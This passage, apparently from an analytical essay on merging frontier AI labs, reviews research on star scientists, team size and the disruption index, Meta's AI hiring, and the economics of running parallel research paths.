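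The dismissals still did damage. Waldinger's *Quality Matters* (2010) found that mathematics students in departments that lost good professors were less likely to publish their dissertations in a top journal or to become full professors. His *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) found that the output of whole departments fell and stayed low for decades. Losing stars was especially harmful because they attracted other successful scientists. Stars may therefore matter more for recruitment and training than for the daily work of established colleagues.

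*The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021) tracked about 110,000 American inventors as they moved between cities. Inventors who moved to a city with more people in their field produced more and better patents. The elasticity was about 0.07, so doubling the size of a cluster would raise each inventor's output by about 5%, and tripling it would raise output by about 8%.

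Moretti also used the decline of Kodak, the photography company based in Rochester, New York, as a natural experiment. As digital cameras destroyed Kodak's business, the city's cluster shrank by about half compared with other cities, and inventors at other companies in Rochester became about 21% less productive. An elasticity of 0.07 would predict a fall of only about 5%. Kodak's collapse probably harmed other companies in ways besides removing inventors, such as depriving them of a customer.

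### Why the studies disagree

*Superstar Extinction* studied life scientists who had worked directly with the stars, while Waldinger's professors only shared a department with the people they lost, and many may have worked on unrelated problems. A 2009 version of his paper also looked at coauthors and found that losing an average one reduced output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Direct collaboration therefore seems to matter in both settings, while sharing a department matters much less.

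Moretti's result looks harder to reconcile with this because most inventors in a city never work together, but his estimate also includes other benefits of a large cluster, such as making it easier to find suppliers, specialised services and a suitable employer. Most frontier labs already have offices in or near San Francisco, so their researchers can benefit from a large cluster without a merger.

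Competition may explain some of the rest. When a famous professor leaves, colleagues may get more students, equipment and attention, which can hide the effect of losing the professor's advice. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, found evidence of such competition in the opposite case, when Soviet mathematicians arrived in the United States. American mathematicians in the same fields became less productive, probably because the number of jobs and journal pages hardly changed. Researchers at a frontier lab also compete for a limited resource, chips.

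A merger would immediately give 2,000 people new colleagues, but few would work together unless managers mixed the former labs' teams. If gaining a star collaborator helped as much as losing one hurt, each person who gained one might become 5% to 8% more productive. That gain would be worthwhile but much smaller than the estimated effects of selection, and mixing the teams would add coordination costs.

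### Too many stars

Selecting the best researchers raises the proportion of stars in a lab, which could eventually hurt its performance. *Too Many Cooks Spoil the Broth* (Groysberg, Polzer and Elfenbein, 2011) studied Wall Street research departments, using a magazine ranking to identify star analysts. Departments performed better as the proportion of stars rose, but the gains shrank, and beyond a certain proportion performance declined. The pattern was strongest where the stars covered only a few industries. The stars may have competed for status or failed to combine their work. The study accounted for the analysts' individual performance, but it was observational, so departments with many stars may have differed in other ways.

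Swaab, Schaerer and colleagues (2014) reported a similar curve in sport in *The Too-Much-Talent Effect*. In basketball and football, more top players helped a team up to a point and then hurt it. Basketball teams with too many top players coordinated worse, which seemed to explain their poorer results. Extra talent didn't hurt in baseball, where players depend less on each other.

The basketball result has not held up well. Researchers often test whether too much talent hurts a team by fitting a parabola to the data, but a parabola can turn downwards even when the real curve only flattens out. Gula, Vaci and colleagues (2021) re-examined basketball in *Never Too Much* and found that extra talent kept helping, although by less and less. Diminishing returns to stars therefore look more likely than harm.

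Pooling leaves the proportion of stars unchanged, so none of this is an argument against it. The problem is relevant to a lab that recruits only stars, especially if they all want to lead the same few projects. AI researchers also depend on each other more than baseball players do.

Moving stars can also make them less productive. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) followed more than 1,000 star analysts and found that those who changed employers performed worse for at least five years on average. Those who moved with teammates or joined a firm with better resources showed no significant decline. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) found that eight years after an American inventor died prematurely, their co-inventors had 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations, than they would otherwise have had. A merger therefore has one advantage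 over hiring individual stars, because it can keep existing teams together.

### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta has tried selection on a large scale. In June 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hired Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI, as chief AI officer. Wang's job included helping recruit a small group of very highly paid researchers for a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Later that month, Fortune (2025) reported that Meta had hired four researchers from OpenAI, one of whom had led OpenAI's Perception team.

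NDTV Profit's *Joshua Gross Rejoins Meta From Thinking Machines Lab* reports a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Meta had offered signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Altman was trying to keep the people Meta was recruiting, so he isn't a neutral source. Still, offers near that size are hard to explain if a lab's taste is the average of its staff's. If 50 people with three times the average taste joined an organisation of 2,000, the average would rise by only about 5%. Meta presumably expected its recruits to set the direction for many others. It may also have been paying for their knowledge of OpenAI's methods, or to stop OpenAI from using their skills, and neither would speed up the field as a whole.

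The new division also lost at least eight employees within two months of its launch, according to a Business Insider report relayed by TipRanks. Most were veterans who had helped build Meta's core AI infrastructure, but some were new hires. Meta replied that some departures were normal for an organisation of that size. Eight is very few for a division that Fortune (2025) described in August as employing thousands of engineers, scientists and product managers. But if research works as Kremer described, losing the people who keep the training systems running could offset some of the benefit of hiring stars. Wang was also reorganising the division in August, and reportedly closed at least one team.

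Companies continued to recruit each other's AI researchers in 2026. In January, Bloomberg's *Apple Loses More AI Researchers and Siri Executive in New Exits* (2026) reported that an Apple researcher had joined Meta's superintelligence group. By April, Meta had reportedly hired five founding members of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up with about 130 employees founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. The start-up had also hired Soumith Chintala, who created the widely used PyTorch software, from Meta as its chief technology officer.

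Some star researchers didn't stay at any lab for long. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reported in August that Metz was moving to Meta. He had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines Lab and returned to OpenAI earlier the same year. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, was leaving Meta by September, less than a year after joining. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that he had delayed his departure until Meta had successfully launched its Muse models and assistant. A lab that has to replace its stars every year gains less from selecting them, although researchers who move also bring knowledge to their next lab.

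Meta released the first Muse model in April 2026, about ten months after Wang arrived. The release shows that the new group could deliver a model family, but not whether the hiring sped up Meta's research, because a successful launch can come from more chips, better data or a larger budget as well as from better methods. Nobody outside Meta has published a measure of how efficiently Meta turned computing power into capability before and after the hiring.

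We also can't observe how Meta would have done with its old staff. The company changed its leadership, teams and recruitment at almost the same time, while AI coding agents were improving at every lab. Comparing it with OpenAI or Google DeepMind wouldn't solve the problem, because Meta was hiring from its rivals, and any harm this did to them would make Meta look better. Even a clear success would be weak evidence for a merger, since most of the people Meta hired came without their old teams, code and chips.

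## Whether large or small teams make the breakthroughs

The law of motion treats research progress as a single quantity, so it doesn't separate small improvements to a training method from ideas that replace the method. Some researchers think that large teams mostly produce improvements and that small teams produce most of the ideas that replace existing methods. If they are right, a merged lab might work faster on familiar problems but become worse at finding new approaches. Others think the apparent difference between large and small teams comes from a faulty measure.

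### Why teams have grown

The average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Costly equipment can't be the only reason, because mathematicians need little of it, and the share of their papers written by teams rose from 19% to 57%. The trend has continued. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) uses data in which single authors wrote 49% of papers in the 1950s and 13% in the 2010s. The share with ten or more authors rose from less than 0.1% to 6%.

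The economist Benjamin Jones (2008) offers one explanation in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*. (Charles Jones, who proposed the law of motion, is a different economist.) As knowledge accumulates, each generation has to learn more before it can add anything new. People can study for longer or specialise more narrowly, but a narrow specialist can do less alone and needs colleagues who know the rest. Becker and Murphy treated specialisation as a benefit of greater knowledge, whereas Benjamin Jones sees it partly as a way of coping with a burden that also slows economic growth.

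This explains why a difficult project might need ten people instead of two, but not why a lab would need 3,000 instead of 1,000, unless the smaller lab lacks some of the specialists.

Larger teams also write more of the most cited papers. By 2000, a team's science or engineering paper was 6.3 times as likely as a single author's to receive at least 1,000 citations, although single authors had written the most cited papers in the 1950s. But a paper can attract citations by starting a new line of research or by completing an old one, and a citation count doesn't distinguish between them.

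### The disruption index

Funk and Owen-Smith developed an index for patents in 2017 that tries to make this distinction, and other researchers have since applied it to papers. The idea is that if a paper replaces earlier work, later researchers will cite it without citing the sources it built on. If it extends earlier work, they will cite it together with those sources. The disruption index of a paper is:

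D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

Here i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, j is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and k is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. D runs from −1 to 1. Researchers call a paper with a positive score disruptive and one with a negative score developing.

Suppose a paper, F, has two references, A and B, and ten later papers cite F. Six of them cite neither A nor B, and the other four also cite A. Another ten later papers cite A or B but not F. F then has a D of (6 − 4)/20, or 0.10, which makes it mildly disruptive.

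Now suppose F had also cited C, a popular paper on methods. Two of the six papers that seemed to cite F alone also cite C, so they move from i to j. Another 30 papers cite C but not F, so they add to k.

| F's reference list | i | j | k | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 6 | 4 | 10 | 0.10 |
| A, B and C | 4 | 6 | 40 | −0.04 |

One extra reference has changed F's classification from disruptive to developing, although the research is the same. The larger k also pulls the score towards zero. Most of the dispute over team size is about how often this kind of change happens in real data.

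### The case for small teams

*Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) uses a dataset of more than 65 million works: 42 million journal articles, 5 million US patents and 16 million software projects from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. For software, it counts copying another project's code as citing it. The software results are based on only 26,900 of the 16 million projects, because the rest had too few of these links to analyze.

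To check the index, Wu and colleagues asked 20 scholars to name disruptive and developing papers in their fields. The disruptive papers had an average D in the top 2%, while the developing ones averaged in the bottom 13%. Nobel-winning papers also averaged in the top 2%.

In all three datasets, disruption fell as teams grew. The most disruptive 5% of papers included 8.6% of single-author papers, 72% above the average rate, but only 1.4% of ten-author papers. Yet ten-author teams were about 50% more likely to write a highly cited paper. The gap in disruption was widest among the most cited papers, so papers with few citations can't account for it.

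Wu and colleagues used author fixed effects to compare papers by the same person. Across 38 million authors, the same people tended to write less disruptive papers when they had more coauthors. Lasting differences between people, such as original people preferring small teams, therefore can't be the whole explanation. But a scientist might still take unusual ideas to one trusted colleague and conventional ones to a large group, in which case the idea would determine the size of the team.

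Small teams also drew less than larger teams on recent and popular papers. Among single-author papers, 7.2% were in the 5% of all papers that cited the oldest work, compared with 1.6% of ten-author papers.

Engineering and computer science were the only consistent exceptions to the pattern. Wu and colleagues noted that researchers in these fields publish mainly at conferences, and that their database covered only journals. The exception may therefore come from missing data, but the study still provides little direct evidence about computer science, the field that includes AI research.

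### The argument over citations

Scientists now cite far more papers than they used to. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli argued in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) that longer reference lists push D towards zero, as C did in the example. The 1953 paper on the structure of DNA has a D of 0.96 and the 2001 paper on the human genome has a D of −0.017, but the DNA paper cited 6 works and the genome paper cited 452.

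They tested this with *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which introduced an online-only format for longer papers in 2011. Between 2011 and 2015, the online-only papers had 57 references on average, compared with 41 for the ordinary articles, but similar numbers of authors and citations. Their D scores were slightly closer to zero, and the longer reference lists accounted for all of the average difference.

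Petersen and colleagues then examined 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015. After they adjusted for the numbers of references and citations, disruption rose slightly with team size. The difference between papers with 2 authors and papers with 25 was only 0.09 standard deviations, which they considered noise.

They also objected to the 2019 study's use of percentiles, because most papers have a D so close to zero that a tiny change moves them far up or down the ranking. In the 2019 study, for example, review articles had an average D of −0.0009, which is at the 46th percentile, and the original research they reviewed had an average of 0.0008, at the 77th. A difference of 0.0017 on a scale from −1 to 1 moved the average by 31 percentiles.

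In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) replied that Petersen and colleagues had counted only the citations each paper received in its first five years. Small teams' papers often take longer to attract attention. Lin and colleagues also found that disruption rose with team size when they used the same statistical model and a five-year window. But the relationship turned negative when they extended the window to about ten years, and stayed negative at 20 and 25 years.

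Some of these comparisons used papers from different years, which could have affected the result, but calculating both versions for the same 676,831 papers from 2005 gave the same reversal. This is good evidence that five years is too short, but it doesn't address the objection to percentiles or show that the difference is large.

### Making the reference lists equally long

Huang and Xie tried to remove the effect of reference lists directly. They analysed 47 million publications that had at least five references and one citation. First they confirmed that D fell as teams grew. Then they randomly deleted references from multi-author papers until every team size had roughly the same distribution of list lengths as single-author papers, and recalculated D.

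The slope reversed, and larger teams now had higher average scores with citation windows of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 30 years and with no limit, so the length of the window can't explain the result. This test used papers published before 1990, because only those had a full 30 years of citations, but the shorter windows gave similar results for later papers.

They also made artificial citation networks by shuffling which papers cited which, while keeping the numbers of references and citations almost the same. Shuffling removes any real difference in disruption. About 85% of the decline in D from short to long reference lists remained, so most of the decline could arise even if papers with long lists were no less original.

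However, random deletion may correct too much. Suppose F has all three references, and the deletion removes A, the paper F mainly built on. The four later papers that cited both F and A now seem to cite F alone, and D rises from −0.04 to 0.14. Deletion removes more references from larger teams' papers, so more of their developing papers could end up looking disruptive. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion changes which references remain as well as how many, and they don't claim that it isolates a cause.

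Their explanation also depends on larger teams having longer lists, but in their averages, single authors had the longest lists in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s.

| Average number of references | One author | Four authors | Ten or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1970s | 20.6 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| 1980s | 24.7 | 20.1 | 22.3 |
| 1990s | 28.0 | 24.0 | 27.9 |
| 2000s | 32.9 | 27.9 | 34.8 |
| 2010s | 35.8 | 34.7 | 43.1 |

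This counts against the explanation but doesn't refute it. A few very long reference lists can raise an average, and single authors also wrote more papers with very short lists, which tend to have the highest D scores. The reversal among papers from before 1990 suggests that these short lists affected the scores more than the averages did. Still, the claim that larger teams cite more is too simple for much of the disputed period.

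### Scoring one reference at a time

Huang and Xie proposed a replacement, the one-reference disruption index, or 1D. It applies the same formula to a paper and just one of its references, repeats this for the others and averages the scores. In practice, they drew 30 references at random for each paper, sometimes drawing the same one more than once, because this was faster than using every reference. For F, the calculation with all three references is:

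| Reference | Later papers citing it and F | Later papers citing it but not F | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 8 | (6 − 4)/18 = 0.11 |
| B | 0 | 2 | (10 − 0)/12 = 0.83 |
| C | 2 | 30 | (8 − 2)/40 = 0.15 |

The average is 0.36, so F looks clearly disruptive, although its D was slightly negative. Each score uses only one reference, so the papers that cite C no longer affect the comparison between F and A.

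Huang and Xie tested 1D on six collections of papers that experts had recognised as important, including work behind Nobel Prizes, Turing Awards and Lasker Awards. They measured how often a randomly chosen paper from a collection scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary paper, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The rate for 1D was between 94% and 98% in every collection, while the rate for D ranged from 79% for the Turing Award down to 26% for *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year.

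Average 1D rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. It increased with team size in all four broad areas of science and in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. A caption in the supplement gives the rise as only 0.019 instead of 0.06, with no explanation for the difference. A rise of 0.06 would be about 0.4 of the standard deviation across papers, and a rise of 0.019 would be about 0.13.

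Huang and Xie warn that the relationship may not be causal. Large teams may have more money or choose different topics, and adding an author to a paper wouldn't necessarily make it more disruptive. Their results cover only scientific publications, so the 2019 findings on patents and software have not been tested with this method.

### The reply to the new measure

Lingfei Wu, who co-wrote the 2019 study, responded with two colleagues in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026). They give the example of the Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that forms in some gases near absolute zero. In 1995 one group produced it for the first time, with rubidium atoms. Soon afterwards another group made a condensate more than a hundred times larger from sodium. The sodium paper contributed to a Nobel Prize, but it extended the rubidium result rather than replacing it.

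The sodium paper's D is −0.55, which fits this history, but its 1D is 0.61. The 1D score is an equal average of comparisons with each cited paper, so several minor sources can outweigh the one that mattered most. The comparison with the rubidium paper alone gives −0.59, but the sodium paper also cited less famous work on traps for holding atoms, and two of those comparisons gave 0.89 and 0.96.

The invented example has the same problem. If F also cited an obscure paper that nobody else ever cited, D would stay at −0.04, but the comparison with the obscure paper would give a perfect score of 1 and raise F's 1D from 0.36 to 0.52. Longer reference lists may include more papers like this, so 1D could favour papers with long lists, just as D penalised them. Among papers with the same number of authors, Lin and colleagues found that 1D rose with the length of the list.

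Huang and Xie also defined a version of 1D that gives more weight to highly cited references. In the example, this version would rise only from 0.18 to 0.20 when F added the obscure paper, so it seems less vulnerable to the problem. But they used the equal-weight version for their main results.

The reply also questions whether prizes are a good test of disruption. Of 511 Nobel Prize papers, 107 had a negative D, which suggests that work that develops existing ideas can also win a Nobel Prize. All but one of those 107 had a positive 1D. When Lin and colleagues used only the size of D and ignored its sign, it ranked Nobel papers above ordinary ones 89% of the time, up from 78%. Part of 1D's success may therefore come from identifying important papers, whether they disrupt earlier work or develop it.

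Citation counts may explain more of it. A paper's score against a reference can't be negative if the reference has fewer than half as many citations as the paper, so 1D will be high for almost any very heavily cited paper. Prize-winning papers usually have many citations, and so do papers by large teams. Huang and Xie showed that the number of references alone couldn't consistently identify the recognised papers, but the same test with citation counts would be more informative.

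To avoid deleting references, Lin and colleagues then compared papers that had the same number to begin with. Using 9.4 million journal articles, they found that papers with several authors were more likely than single-author papers to be among the 5% with the lowest D, especially if they had ten or more authors. This supports the claim that large teams do more work that is strongly developing. It is weaker support for the claim that small teams do more disruptive work, because it covers only the developing end of the scale, and large teams could produce more extreme papers of both kinds.

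The two groups disagree even about whether D falls as reference lists grow. Huang and Xie found that it falls steeply up to about 30 references, whereas Lin and colleagues found no consistent trend among papers with the same number of authors. The groups selected papers differently, which may explain the conflict. Both studies appeared in October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check either one.

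### Small teams inside a large lab

Neither result is much evidence about the effects of a whole lab's size. In the 2019 study, 98% of articles had between one and ten authors, and Huang and Xie put all teams of more than nine authors into one group. A frontier lab of 1,000 people could have 100 teams of ten, and a merger of three such labs could keep all 300 teams.

The 2019 patent data come closer to this situation. Wu and colleagues looked separately at the five companies with the most patents and found that there too, larger teams' patents were generally less disruptive. If this reflects a real difference rather than longer reference lists, small teams can keep their advantage while working for a very large employer.

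However, managers may not keep the teams small. A merged lab would have enough chips to run larger experiments, which may need more people, and Conway thought that managers with more staff tend to put too many of them on a design. University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, an article about the 2019 study, says that only a single, massive collaboration could carry out the Large Hadron Collider experiment. The largest training runs may also require one.

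Small teams may also lose their advantage if they have to satisfy a large organisation. Among papers that acknowledged funding from major government agencies, Wu and colleagues found that small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. They suggested that reviewers might prefer cautious proposals, or that small teams might feel bound to the plan they had submitted. If so, a team of five that has to persuade the management of a 3,000-person lab to give it chips may behave much like a team of 50. James Evans, a co-author of the 2019 study, recommended funding many small and "largely disconnected efforts", so he was arguing for independence as well as small size.

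Even a correct measure of disruption wouldn't measure effective research output. A method that halves the computing power needed for training might count as developing rather than disruptive, since later researchers would use it together with earlier methods, but it would double a lab's efficiency. A disruptive idea might have no practical effect for years. If small teams' work often takes a decade to become influential, as Lin and colleagues found in 2025, a government trying to win a race lasting two or three years may care more about work that develops existing methods.

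The percentages are also per paper, not per researcher. If ten people each wrote one paper alone, they would produce on average 0.86 papers in the most disruptive 5%. As a team, they would need to write about 61 papers to match this at the 1.4% rate. But authors contribute to several papers at once and spend different amounts of time on each, so nobody can tell from these figures how many disruptive ideas a lab would gain or lose by changing the size of its teams.

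### Flat and hierarchical teams

Two teams of ten can work very differently, depending on how many members help decide what to do. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, measured this with the L-ratio, the share of a paper's authors who had a leading role, such as conceiving, designing or supervising the research, or writing the paper. A ten-author team with two leaders has an L-ratio of 0.2, and one where everybody leads has a ratio of 1. They called teams with a low ratio tall and those with a high ratio flat.

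They trained a machine-learning model on 89,575 papers whose authors had stated who did what. The model predicted roles from information such as each author's career length and previous publications, and they applied it to 16.4 million papers without such statements. The predictions were useful but far from exact, with a correlation of 0.66 between predicted and actual L-ratios.

Xu and colleagues found that flat teams more often combined topics that rarely appear together, and that their papers did less to develop existing ideas. Papers by tall teams received more citations in the first ten years, while those by flat teams received more after twenty years. Leaders published more papers in tall teams, but supporting members published more in flat ones. These patterns remained when the researchers compared the same person's work in different teams and adjusted for team size.

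The result on development uses the disruption index, so it is open to the same objections. Xu and colleagues list team size and the authors' career ages as controls, but not the number of references. The result on unusual combinations doesn't have this problem because it uses keywords instead of citations. But Xu and colleagues say the causes are unclear. Experienced scientists may form flat teams when they want to explore something new and tall ones when they already know what needs doing.

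The long-term trend is also uncertain. Xu and colleagues found that the share of teams in which fewer than half the authors led rose from 50% in 1950 to 70% in 2015. But *Not Just Large* (2026), a study of 150,817 papers that state each author's role, found that teams were becoming flatter in every country it covered. The studies used different data and may have defined leadership differently.

A merger could lower a lab's L-ratio even if its teams stayed the same size, which is a risk for its research. Suppose five people in each ten-person team help design its research. If the new management took over most of those decisions and left two people in each team with a say, the L-ratio would fall from 0.5 to 0.2. Xu and colleagues argue that an organisation can also raise the ratio without hiring or dismissing anybody, by giving more people leading roles. But *Not Just Large* distinguishes intellectual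 from managerial leadership and warns that they may affect innovation differently, so appointing more managers might not help.

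## What is lost when independent labs stop searching separately

A merged lab could keep all its teams small and still lose the independence of three separate managements. Today, when one lab rejects an idea, two others may still try it. This independence is valuable if the labs would make different choices; otherwise, they are mostly repeating each other's work.

### The arithmetic of parallel attempts

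Suppose three labs try to solve the same problem, and each has a 20% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.8³, or 51.2%, so at least one succeeds 48.8% of the time. But the labs may all rely on the same assumption and so succeed or fail together, which leaves the chance of at least one success at 20%. If this happens half the time, the overall chance is halfway between 48.8% and 20%, or about 34%.

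| How often the three attempts share one fate | Chance that at least one succeeds |
| --- | --- |
| Never | 49% |
| A quarter of the time | 42% |
| Half the time | 34% |
| Three quarters of the time | 27% |
| Always | 20% |

A merger doesn't have to move the labs down this table, because one management can fund three teams and tell them to use different approaches. The loss depends on how much more similar the teams' work becomes when they share leaders, tools and project rankings. Separate labs aren't fully independent either, since they read the same papers and hire each other's staff. If their outcomes are already tied together half the time, and those of the merged lab's teams would be too, the merger loses nothing.

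Each merged team might also have a better chance of success, because it would know what all three labs had learned. In the worst case for the merger, the three labs were fully independent before it, and their teams share a single outcome half the time afterwards. Each team's chance would then have to rise from 20% to about 31% to bring the chance that at least one succeeds back to 49%. This loss of independence matters less when each attempt is likely to succeed. If each has an 80% chance, the chance of at least one success falls only from 99% to 90%.

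### One sponsor, several paths

The economist Richard Nelson made the classic argument for parallel research in 1961, using the example of a new fighter aircraft. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) explains the example, in which nobody knows in advance which designs are good. A prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months and has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. A poor design needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and then finish a good one, if there is one.

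With one prototype, the expected total cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100, or $90 million. With two, the chance that both are poor is 36%, and the expected cost falls to $88 million, even after paying for the second prototype. The last column of the table adds $1 million for each month of waiting, Nelson's assumed cost of delay.

| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
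| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| 5 | $103.9 million | 42.3 months | $146.2 million |

Building three prototypes is best on these numbers. But the Air Force pays for all of them, so the example is a reason to try several designs, not to have several independent sponsors. A merged lab could likewise try three training methods.

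*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) made an earlier version of this argument. It recommended parallel projects most clearly when the advance is large, nobody knows which alternative is best and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. The first two conditions describe frontier AI research fairly well. The third holds for methods that a lab can test on small models. When a method works only on large models, the prototype may need a large share of a lab's chips, and a merged lab could run more such prototypes than any of the three could alone.

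Scherer objected that Nelson had ignored the option of building prototypes one after another. If the Air Force tests one design, starts a second only if the first is poor, and stops after three, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, less than for any number of parallel prototypes. The expected time rises to 65.7 months, about 19 months longer than with three at once. Parallel attempts are therefore mainly a way to spend money to save time, and they are worth more when the result is more valuable.

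Testing in sequence also requires each team to know what the others have found. In another of Scherer's examples, each project has a 5% chance of success, and a manager wants a 95% chance of at least one success within six periods. The cheapest plan is to start 6 projects in the first period and then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 in the next five, stopping as soon as one works. Labs that keep their results secret can't follow such a plan together, because none knows when another has succeeded or failed.

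The atomic bomb project shows that one management can pursue several methods at once when the stakes are high. According to Scherer, the US authorities initially backed five ways of producing the nuclear material, at an expected cost of about $100 million each, and took four of them into production. The ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the centrifuge was one of the two favourites, but it proved intractable, and the authorities cancelled its production plant less than a year later. If they had saved money by backing only the two favourites, they would have been left with one method. A merged AI lab would have a fixed supply of chips, at least at first, so its managers would find it harder to keep funding methods they had ranked fourth or fifth.

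### Whether rivals choose different projects

All this assumes that separate labs try different things. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) argued in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* that rivals tend to choose projects that are too similar. In their model, society benefits only from the best result, because a second discovery of the same thing adds nothing. The benefit to society is the same whoever makes the discovery, but each competitor wants to make it first because the winner gets the whole reward.

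Suppose two labs can each work on idea A, which has a 30% chance of succeeding, or idea B, which has an independent 15% chance. If both labs choose A, they succeed or fail together. Whenever both labs succeed, each is equally likely to finish first.

| | First lab wins | Second lab wins | Somebody succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both work on A | 15% | 15% | 30% |
| Second lab switches to B | 27.75% | 12.75% | 40.5% |

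If the second lab switched to B, the chance that somebody succeeds would rise by more than a third, but the switch would hurt that lab and help its rival, so both labs stay with A. The second lab would switch only if B had a better than 18% chance of success. A manager who ran both groups and cared only about success would put one on each idea, however unlikely B was to work, because a second team on A adds nothing in this example. A merger could therefore increase the variety of research.

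The result depends on the less popular projects being worse or more expensive. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, studied a similar race and found that neither firms nor society cared about the similarity of projects in itself. That fits the example, because the second lab would switch to B if it were as promising as A. Dasgupta and Maskin also called their conclusion tentative. Their model has only two competitors and assumes that they know each other's costs and rewards, which AI labs don't.

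Letina's *The road not taken* is less favourable to mergers. In its model, a merger reduces both duplication and the variety of projects, whereas fiercer competition among firms reduces duplication and increases variety.

The two models differ partly because Dasgupta and Maskin compared the market with what would be best for society, whereas a merged company would choose what is best for itself. A company that already earns money from one method gains less from a second method that would merely replace it. If the merged lab were a government project that wanted a result as soon as possible, it would have a reason to try several methods at once, while a private monopoly might be content with its existing products.

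*Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* uses a simple probability model to show that some duplication of research is worthwhile because it raises the chance of success, but that competing firms may duplicate too much. After a merger, managers might cut only the excess, or they might also cut duplication that was useful.

### Kitcher's philosopher-monarch

Philosophers of science have studied the same problem, leaving out companies and profits. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists who all want to know the structure of an important molecule. They all use the one of two methods that they agree is more likely to work, although the community would have a better chance if some of them tried the other. Kitcher asked how a "philosopher-monarch" with complete control of the scientists would divide them between the two methods.

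In one version of his model, the chance that a method delivers an answer when n people work on it is:

p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance that the method would work with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly it responds to extra people. For simplicity, Kitcher assumed that at most one of the methods can deliver. With N people in total, the best number to put on the better method is:

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

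Suppose the better method has a p of 0.6, the weaker one has a p of 0.2, and k is 0.001. For a lab of 1,000 acting alone, the formula assigns about 1,049 people to the better method, which is more than the lab has, so the lab should put everyone on it. If three such labs all do this, and their efforts add up perfectly, the chance of success is 57%. A manager of all 3,000 people would put about 950 on the weaker method and raise the chance to almost 65%. In this example, an organisation benefits from working on an unpopular method only when it is large or takes account of what the others are doing.

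However, Kitcher assumed that his monarch had an "unerring eye" for the merits of each theory. If the leaders of the merged lab thought that the weaker method had a p of 0.02 instead of 0.2, under the formula they would assign nobody to it. With three separate labs, only one would have to disagree for the method to be tried. If that lab had 1,000 people working on it, whatever its reasons, the chance of success would again be almost 65%.

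Kitcher's historical examples support keeping a few dissenters. In the 1920s and 1930s, physical calculations seemed to prove that no force could move the continents. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift anyway, and Kitcher thought this was better than everyone giving up. A single management that accepted the calculations would have had little reason to fund du Toit's work.

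Kitcher also considered methods that achieve little until they have a critical mass of people. In that case, the monarch should divide the workforce between two methods if each can reach its full potential with less than half of it. If the better method could use the whole workforce, everyone should work on that one. Merging labs helps most with methods that are too big for any one lab. If no method needs more than 1,000 people, three labs of that size can cover three methods.

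Wanting credit for a discovery can also spread researchers across different projects. Zollman recounts in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* that Kitcher and Michael Strevens concluded that science's existing credit system divides the work well, because it gives scientists a reason to leave a crowded field. Dasgupta and Maskin, however, thought that academics' projects were "far too similar" under much the same rewards. In the example with ideas A and B, rivalry leads labs to pursue different ideas when the alternative is nearly as good, but not when it is unlikely to work. Merging labs removes this incentive, and managers would have to replace it with deliberate planning.

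### How sharing results can end a search too early

Even researchers who start out with different opinions may agree too soon if they see all of each other's results. Zollman gives an example of four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment and a new one that is actually better. They already understand the old treatment but can learn about the new one only by using it. Each researcher uses the treatment they think is better.

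C and D try the new treatment, and by bad luck both get slightly discouraging results. Each result is 1.5 times as likely if the new treatment is worse than if it is better, so seeing both divides the odds that it is better by 2.25.

| Researcher | Belief that the new treatment is better | After seeing both results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 33% | 18% |
| B | 49% | 30% |
| C | 51% | 32% |
| D | 66% | 46% |

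All four now use the old treatment. They learn nothing about the new one this way, so they never return to it. The chance of two such results is 16%. If D had not heard about C's result, D's belief would have fallen only to 56%, and D would have run another experiment.

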